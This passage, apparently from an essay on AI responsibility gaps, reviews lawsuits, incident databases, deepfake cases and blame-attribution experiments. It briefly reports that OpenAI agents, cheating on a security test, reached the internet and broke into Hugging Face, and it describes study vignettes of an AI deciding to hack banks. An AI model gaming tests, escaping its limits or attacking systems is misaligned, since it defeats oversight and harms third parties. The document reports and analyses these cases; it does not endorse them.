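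Danaher and the court in *Walters* are right that foreseeing a risk is not enough for negligence. If OpenAI's count is correct, its chatbot made more than a hundred referrals to outside help, which is a real precaution, and ending every sad conversation would leave some people with nobody to talk to. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI should have done more, for example by checking ages, ending certain conversations or alerting a parent. It introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam's death. Juries regularly decide whether a company should have done more, and they don't need a new theory of responsibility to do so.

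On the present evidence, the behaviour was foreseeable in the sense that matters to the thesis. OpenAI could not have predicted the conversation with Adam Raine, but it had known for years that such conversations were possible. Whether it took reasonable care has yet to be decided. A jury might find that it did, which would make the case a serious candidate for a true responsibility gap.

A better candidate for a case with nobody to blame would be one in which the user gave no sign of distress. Suppose an adult asks a well-tested chatbot for help with a sad short story, the chatbot helps as any kind editor might, and the conversation confirms him in a decision he has told nobody about. The company could have done everything right, but a human editor could have given the same help and also done everything right, so by Königs's standard this would be an ordinary tragedy.

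Some lawyers expect the main problem to be AI systems that nobody owns. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, based on medieval English law on animals. They compare a chatbot with a clear owner to a dog, and a dangerous system without an identifiable owner to a wolf. New York City's business chatbot, for example, wrongly advised employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Under the proposal, the city is responsible for that advice even though nobody at City Hall wrote it. If a dangerous system has no identifiable owner, there may be nobody to hold legally responsible.

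The comparison to a wolf is helpful, but an AI system of this kind would have to come from somewhere. Farrar's closest example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI was surprised, but everyone knew the agents were its own. If a future system escapes and nobody can trace it, the victims will first face an evidence gap. Only someone who finds out who released the system, and how carefully, could tell whether there was a true gap, with nobody to blame.

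## What incident databases show about who answers for harm

Incident databases include harms that never reached a lawyer, so they partly make up for the bias in court cases. The founders of the best known, the AI Incident Database (AIID), took the idea from aviation, where public accident records have helped the whole industry learn from each failure.

The AIID has no investigators, unlike aviation, where specialists investigate accidents and publish what they find. Someone reads about an incident, usually in the news, and submits the article through a web form, and an editor decides whether to add it. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the editors' guide defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Nobody has to establish that the AI caused the harm or that anyone was careless.

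### Why the database cannot give frequencies

Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and contributors submit only a small fraction of what journalists publish, almost all of it in English. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each, and that the most active are current or former editors. Seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings, but that number may reflect the interests of a small team more than the system's record.

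Calculating how often harm occurs also requires the total number of times people used a system, which the AIID doesn't have. Without that figure, ten incidents could mean that a product is dangerous or just that a billion people use it.

Larger collections have the same weakness. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIID with two similar databases and, after removing duplicates, counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. All three databases depend on media coverage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound. That is plausible for totals, but percentages will be skewed if reporters cover fake celebrity videos more eagerly than wrongly refused benefits.

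### Known companies and missing answers

Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded the AIID on March 10, 2025, when it contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. The database already had fields for the developer and the deployer. The researchers sorted incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether they were the same, treating entries such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown. They also read every incident description and created eight overlapping groups of victims. The largest was the public, meaning people harmed during ordinary activities they can't opt out of, such as walking down the street (39% of incidents). The next largest were users (35%) and vulnerable people (34%).

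In almost 45% of incidents, the same party developed and deployed the system. The developer and the deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents, and neither was known in 9.4%, so about nine incidents in ten had at least one known party to question. This does not refute the responsibility-gap thesis, because Matthias argued that the makers of learning machines would not be at fault, not that they would be hard to find, and the AIID has no field for whether anyone took reasonable care.

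Since 2023 the editors have also tagged "responses", which they define as official public statements about an incident by its alleged developer or deployer. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 met the definition. The others were mostly reactions from victims, parents and politicians, or remarks that journalists or regulators had asked for.

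Many of those remarks shifted the blame. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented authors, said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than advertised said customers could adjust it. Even the official statements explained little. Microsoft published one after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of launch, and a robot company published another after its security robot hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. Companies promised to learn from the incidents but didn't say what they had learned.

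The researchers conclude that having an identifiable responsible party does not lead to more accountability. They base this partly on comparing the 48 incidents with tagged responses to the whole database.

| Developer and deployer | Expected among the 48 if responses were spread evenly | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| The same party | About 22 | About 16 |
| Neither known | 4 or 5 | About 14 |
| All other incidents | About 22 | About 18 |

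These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. An unidentified developer cannot issue a statement, so the tags on the 14 incidents in the second row must come from other people's reactions. Those tags show that anonymous harm makes people angry, but not that anyone answered for it. The shortfall in the first row is only about six incidents and could easily be due to chance.

The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that knowing who built a system is not enough to make them explain themselves. Five official statements for 962 incidents is very few, even if the editors missed some. Pressure from the authorities seems to help. In seven of the incidents with responses, the company that built the system also ran it, and the system harmed the company's users. In three of those seven, the authorities used existing trade, data or other laws against the company. The researchers also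 suggest, on evidence they rightly call tentative, that organisations get better answers than individuals do. Microsoft wrote a blog post about Tay, but it opened an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organisation.

A public statement is also a narrow measure of accountability. The AIID's definition of a response would exclude a verdict such as the one against Tesla in Miami, because it comes from a jury rather than the company.

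### What news reports leave out

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AIID to study whether companies were monitoring their systems when things went wrong. They began with 1,365 incidents, kept those from 2020 to 2026, and removed scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant, which left 480. A program then searched the reports and the database fields for signs that companies had followed the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR), and a voluntary American framework for managing AI risk.

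Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers detected 456 of the 480 incidents (95%). In 77.1% of incidents, the study found no evidence of the ongoing monitoring that the AI Act requires of companies that provide high-risk systems.

These figures reflect news coverage more than what companies do. A reporter writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention how the software company monitors its product. Suppose half of all companies monitor their systems properly, and reporters mention the monitoring in one out of ten stories about those companies. Of 100 stories, 95 won't mention monitoring, but 45 of those will be about companies that monitor properly. The lack of a mention lowers the probability that a company was monitoring from 50% to only about 47%.

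The 95% figure has a similar problem. When a company finds a fault itself and fixes it quietly, there is usually no news story and so no entry in the AIID, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. If an outsider discovers a particular incident, that does suggest the company either missed the problem or kept quiet about it, but the database can't show how often companies catch problems in time.

The researchers' most striking result is partly circular. They judged that companies had at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5% of the incidents detected internally, of which there were only 24, compared with 5.3% of the others. But they decided whether a company had been monitoring partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident detected internally was likely to score well whatever else the company did.

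Judging old incidents by new law is also a problem. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems were due to start later. A company could not have broken them in 2020, and many of the companies may never have offered their systems in the EU. The researchers warn that their coding is not a legal judgment, but they still use the label "non-compliant". The comparison can show what the Act might have required if it had applied. But culpability depends on what a careful company would have done at the time, and later law is a poor guide to that.

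Better evidence exists, but companies hold most of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse causes or hold developers accountable when incident records stay inside the company. Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about important risks, but when Allmendinger and colleagues checked the filings made before and after 1,901 incidents, they found that companies had reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. Many of the others may have been too small to matter to investors, however badly they affected the victims. The AI Act will require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, but not to the public. Outsiders will therefore still lack evidence about who was responsible, and may easily conclude that nobody was.

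### Deepfakes and the unknown culprit

About 80% of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involve deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices made with AI. These incidents are the AIID's clearest examples of harm that nobody answers for, but they provide almost no support for the responsibility-gap thesis.

In 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported that fake nude images of their classmates were circulating in private group chats. One 14-year-old said more than 30 girls were affected. The police investigated but recovered no images, so they struggled to trace who had made them. If the students' account is right, somebody deliberately used an AI tool to turn photographs of real girls into fake nudes, and that person is plainly to blame. The police lacked a name and proof, so the gap in this case is one of evidence.

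Deepfake scams are similar. In one, people posing as the actor Brad Pitt reportedly spent 18 months deceiving a French interior decorator with fake selfies and messages, and she sent them $850,000. The software did what the scammers wanted, unlike the machines that concerned Matthias, which do things nobody ordered. The scammers are to blame, even if we don't know who they are.

When somebody identifies the person behind a deepfake, ordinary law can deal with the case. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters of New Hampshire and others over automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The plaintiffs sued a named man under a federal law on telephone calls, and didn't need a new theory of who is responsible for an AI.

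The person who makes a deepfake may not be the only one at fault. Social media companies let people post deepfakes under false names, and Richards and colleagues observe that this hides the culprit. Yet the public debate and proposed laws focused almost entirely on the person who made the image. A company that sells an app for undressing people in photographs can hardly claim it did not foresee the result. Investigators may therefore be able to identify a company that behaved badly even when the maker stays anonymous.

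Culprits can also escape punishment because the law is weak or untested. The Westfield student and her mother complained that victims had no legal recourse. The US Justice Department said that existing child pornography law covered such images, but it could not point to any prosecution for AI-made ones. In May 2025, the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Before then, a known culprit might have gone unpunished, which would have been an enforcement gap.

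Blame would be harder to assign if a user asked for an innocent picture and the program produced a recognisable nude of a real person. Whether anyone was to blame would then depend on how carefully the developer had tested the program and filtered its output.

### Studies that almost count outcomes

The most useful test of the thesis would be a study that follows many AI incidents and records whom courts or regulators found at fault. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, though several come close.

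*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to code what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, another database built mainly from news reports. In 51% of them, those responsible for the harm made some kind of statement. Only 15% led to any remedy for the victims, and 6% involved compensation. These figures help show how often victims were paid but not how often anyone was found at fault, because the researchers put regulators' fines, which usually follow a finding of wrongdoing, in the same category as criminal charges, which are only accusations.

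Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, examined 9,705 entries from three databases and classified the 6,893 in which they found a response. Depending on the database, 33.5% to 44.6% of these involved legal or regulatory action. But that category includes lawsuits that had only been filed, and the researchers read only one article per entry, often the earliest, which may have appeared years before any verdict. For example, after ChatGPT falsely stated that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons, he complained to the data-protection authority. The articles cover his complaint but no decision.

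Popchanovska and colleagues found denials of responsibility in only 3.3% to 4.4% of classified entries. This probably understates how often companies deny responsibility, because the researchers meant to count a company's defence in court as litigation, not denial. Companies that say nothing also rarely make the news.

Studies of court decisions have different limits. Yu and colleagues analysed 559 American federal opinions from 2006 to 2026. They recorded the subject, the technology and the parties, but not who won. Corporations made up 77% of the defendants, excluding disputes about AI use in court proceedings. Only 38 opinions mainly concerned harmful conduct, such as negligence. Many cases ended on preliminary questions, such as whether the plaintiff had to go to private arbitration. The researchers searched for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", so they may have missed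 opinions that only mention an "algorithm".

Assunção's *Beyond regulation* describes a collection of 500 decisions from 39 countries and jurisdictions, coded by issue, authority and year. In one of them, a Canadian court upheld a visa refusal that software had influenced, because a human officer had kept the final say. That reasoning resembles UnitedHealth's defence that doctors make the decisions.

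To test the thesis, a study would have to start from harms, not lawsuits. Reports that companies must file by law, such as those NHTSA requires after crashes of automated cars, would be a better source than news stories. Researchers would draw a random sample and follow each incident to its end, including appeals, which could take years. For every party, lawyers would record what it knew beforehand, whether anyone ruled on its fault and by what standard of proof, and what it paid. Researchers could then sort the incidents into the six outcomes illustrated by the cleaning robot.

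The study would also need a comparison group of similar harms that did not involve AI, such as insurance denials that staff decided alone. If true gaps were equally common in both groups, the machines' autonomy would probably not be the cause.

The sample would have to be large, because true gaps may be rare. As a rule of thumb, if something never occurs in a random sample of *n* cases, its real rate is probably below 3/*n*. If 50 incidents included no true gap, the real rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 300 incidents, that limit would fall to 1%. Only incidents with enough evidence to settle who was at fault could count towards these totals.

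## Experiments on whom people blame

Incident databases record what happened after a harm, but not how people decide whom to blame. Psychologists study this by giving many people short stories that differ in one detail, such as whether a human or a computer was driving.

Jurors, prosecutors, officials and voters probably judge real cases with the same habits as the participants in these experiments. If people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the machine, they may blame someone who had little control over it. If they tend to blame the machine itself, a careless company may escape blame, and a case in which someone was at fault may look like a responsibility gap.

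### When a driver and a car both make a mistake

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early version of a paper that appeared in 2020, reports three studies with 786, 382 and 586 participants. The studies described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could step in. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and in the two main studies the car always killed a pedestrian. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, and the researchers analysed the two ratings together.

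In some stories, the main driver was steering safely until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever had made the mistake. In the largest study, they blamed that driver about 63 points more on a 100-point scale than the driver who had done nothing wrong, and whether the driver at fault was a human or a machine made no significant difference.

In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Participants blamed the human more than the machine in these cases. In the second study, a car that drove itself under human supervision, as a Tesla does on Autopilot, received a blame score of about 60, and its supervisor received about 70. A fully automated car with no supervisor received about 76 for the same mistake, so the machine's score was about 16 points lower when a human also failed. Participants thought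 humans and machines were equally competent, so perceived competence does not explain why they blamed the human more. The difference between human and machine disappeared in the third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with the makers of partly automated cars, and suggested that federal rules might work better than lawsuits. They pointed to the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot, in 2016, after which a rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence that he had. However, these studies combined ratings of the car and the company behind it into a single score for the machine, so we can't tell whether participants were being lenient with the car or the company.

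### Sharing responsibility with an assistant

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) studied an AI assistant that only warned a human driver of danger, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. In the main study, 746 people rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100.

When there was a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive, and the assistant's rating was 47 points higher. The first effect was medium and the second large (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the typical spread of the answers, was 0.54 and 0.95). The driver still scored 68 points more than the assistant. When the crash was avoided, the active assistant got about as much credit as the driver, even though participants mostly described it as a tool.

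Participants became less sure that the AI assistant was not responsible for the crash, but it would be an exaggeration to say they blamed it. An inactive assistant scored 143 points less than the driver, so even after a rise of 47 points its average can hardly have been above neutral.

A follow-up with 194 people used a warning system without AI. The system's rating did not rise when it was active. The driver's rating still fell by about 17 points, although the drop was not statistically significant in the researchers' main model. Some of the drop in the driver's rating in the first study may therefore have come from having any warning system, with or without AI.

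### Do people want to punish someone and find no suitable target?

Experiments can test whether people want to punish someone for harm done by robots, which is the psychological half of Danaher's retribution gap, but not whether anyone deserves to be punished.

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story about a medical or military harm caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants' wish to punish averaged 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the human. But they doubted that punishing a machine would satisfy the need for retribution (−0.89 on a scale from −2 to 2) or deter the machine from doing it again (−0.75).

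So people want to punish a machine even though they think it is a poor target for punishment, as Danaher feared. But the same participants also held the machine's manufacturer, its supervisor and others around it responsible, and thought that they deserved punishment too.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's example, in which a weapon bombs surrendering soldiers. Half read about a human pilot and half about an AI pilot. Participants assigned less moral responsibility to the AI than to the human pilot, with effects from *d* = 0.62 in the United States to 1.22 in Germany, but the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. They assigned more responsibility to the general who had sent the aircraft when the pilot was an AI (*d* between 0.58 and 0.73).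 The average across pilot and general hardly changed.

Kneer and Christen conclude that Danaher's hypothesis about people's desire to assign blame seems to be right. Their results suggest that people don't accept that nobody is to blame for a war crime just because a machine committed it. But they asked only about the responsibility of the pilot and the general, and didn't ask about punishment. Whether there was a gap depends on whether the general deserved the extra responsibility. Sparrow would say that he didn't, but someone who thinks it is reckless to send out an unpredictable weapon would say that he did.

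### AI agents and chatbots

Newer studies use systems that resemble today's chatbots and agents. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies in Britain and the United States using stories about hacking bank accounts. The stories differed in who had the idea, who gave the order and who carried it out. Participants gave the human and the AI separate scores from 0 to 100. About 50 to 85 people judged each story, and the average blame scores were as follows.

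| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack banks | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks the AI to make money, and it decides to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| The AI orders a human to hack banks | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks a human to make money, and the human decides to hack banks | 94 | 26 |

People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. When both the human and the AI knew about it, people blamed the human more, regardless of which one gave the order. The user who only asked for money still received a blame score of 50.

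Another of the studies added a developer who had skipped security tests that could have predicted the hacking. This lowered the user's scores but left the AI's almost unchanged. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the harm as the AI, which had done the hacking. They evidently didn't think the AI's independence excused the company that built it.

A court can't assign fault to an AI, because an AI isn't a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whom people blame instead. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in stories about generative AI, including one about a system that deletes a business's data and one about a system that leaks an author's manuscript. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. The researchers then told them that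 the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide it again.

In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one of their two stories. Three participants gave identical answers about the manuscript story at first, but their later answers differed.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
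| One scaled everyone up in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One shifted blame to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, the deployer did not take on all of the AI's share, and some went to the victim or the user. This counts as bias only if the deployer should take all of it. If it is fair to scale up the remaining shares in proportion, only 27% of the answers moved extra blame to the victim or user. The lower figure is the better estimate of bias. Even some of that shift may be reasonable, because in two of the four stories the researchers wrote, the deployer did nothing to cause the harm.

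The shift could still cost victims money, since a victim with a larger share of the fault receives less and a user may be unable to pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose that when deployers and users are both careless, the victim should be able to collect the full compensation from either. They admit that this wouldn't help when the blame moves to the victim.

### Why the results clash

Awad and colleagues found that the human takes more of the blame, while in the basic story by Carro and Lagnado the AI does. Much of this conflict comes from differences between the stories. A supervisor who fails to brake has made a mistake, but a user who asks an AI to make money has not done anything obviously wrong. When the user ordered the hacking, people again put more of the blame on the human.

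Whether people blame an AI more than a human also depends on which human it is compared with. An AI that decided to hack banks drew more blame than its user (74 against 50), but less than a human who made the same decision (94).

How much people blame an AI also depends on whom else the question mentions. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents such as an AI labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They assigned about 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government. An AI will seem much more to blame in a study where the only other candidate is an innocent user. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that how much people blamed a machine also depended on whether they thought blaming one made sense.

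These differences may not explain everything. Nguyen and colleagues note that Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested, which is hard to reconcile with the results for cases where both the car and its driver make mistakes.

### Can an AI shield the institution behind it?

Killoran and Park (2026) warn in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* that an institution can deflect criticism by suggesting that the algorithm made the decision, which hides the people who chose its data, design and use. But Killoran and Park still want investigators to take the public's anger at AI seriously, because it may contain clues about what went wrong. For example, if staff complain that they couldn't change the system's decisions, managers may have taken too much authority away from them. The suggestion is sensible, but Killoran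 and Park don't test it in this opinion piece.

The best evidence that algorithms shield companies from blame comes from discrimination in hiring. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2022) reports eight studies, which found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a human did. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. The main reason was that people didn't think the algorithm was prejudiced. They were right about that, but a company can be negligent without being prejudiced if it fails to check whom its software rejects, and people who look only for a bad motive will miss that negligence.

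Evidence that a more humanlike AI draws blame away from the company is weaker. In one of Joo's experiments, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. Giving the AI a name, a hobby and the ability to make intentional decisions raised its share of responsibility from 6% to 10% and lowered the company's from 29% to 23%. Both changes were barely significant in a one-sided test. In another experiment, where the shares did not have to add up to 100%, the humanlike AI drew more blame but the company did not get less. The company's share may therefore have fallen in the video experiment only because the shares had to add up to 100%.

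*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with real money. Each of 149 participants in Germany solved puzzles and chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another person's payment. The substitute was another participant for some and an algorithm that was equally good at the puzzles for others. The person affected could then raise or cut the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

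After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received about 44 cents more than people who had relied on themselves (*p* = 0.041). Those who had relied on another human received only about 10 cents more, which was not a significant difference. The algorithm's advantage is small, and the researchers did not test directly whether 44 cents was significantly more than 10. Participants didn't seem to exploit this advantage, since they were not significantly more likely to delegate to the algorithm than to a human.

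Companies in real cases have rarely tried to avoid blame by saying the machine acted on its own. Tesla, UnitedHealth and OpenAI all said humans were responsible. If AI shields institutions from blame, it probably does so mostly before a case reaches court, by making people less angry and less likely to complain or sue.

### Juries and prosecutors

The real car cases partly fit the laboratory results. Prosecutors charged the human drivers and not the manufacturers, and the *Benavides* jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla. But that jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla, which does not fit the leniency that Awad and colleagues feared. Prosecutors also had reasons unrelated to psychology for charging the drivers, since it is easier to prove that a driver was looking away than that a particular engineer committed a crime.

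Jurors get much more information than participants in an experiment. They hear from experts and lawyers, may see what a company knew before the accident, and argue with one another before they decide. An experiment's story of a few paragraphs usually leaves out the ignored warnings and internal tests that a finding of negligence depends on, so participants who blame the nearest human may know nothing about anyone else. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Hans in which real jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals and were suspicious of injured people who sued.

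A jury's percentages also reflect more than blame. In some American states, a victim who is mostly at fault gets nothing, and Nguyen and colleagues report that juries there are less likely to put a victim's share of the fault above 50%. In their own experiment, telling participants about such rules made them slightly more likely to choose percentages that helped the victim. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, while giving the same reasons as before.

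Even a well-designed experiment cannot show who deserves blame. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2020) questions whether people's urge to punish shows that punishment is right. The same caution applies to critics of the responsibility-gap thesis. Most people may blame a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution, or nobody may blame one that ignored a warning.
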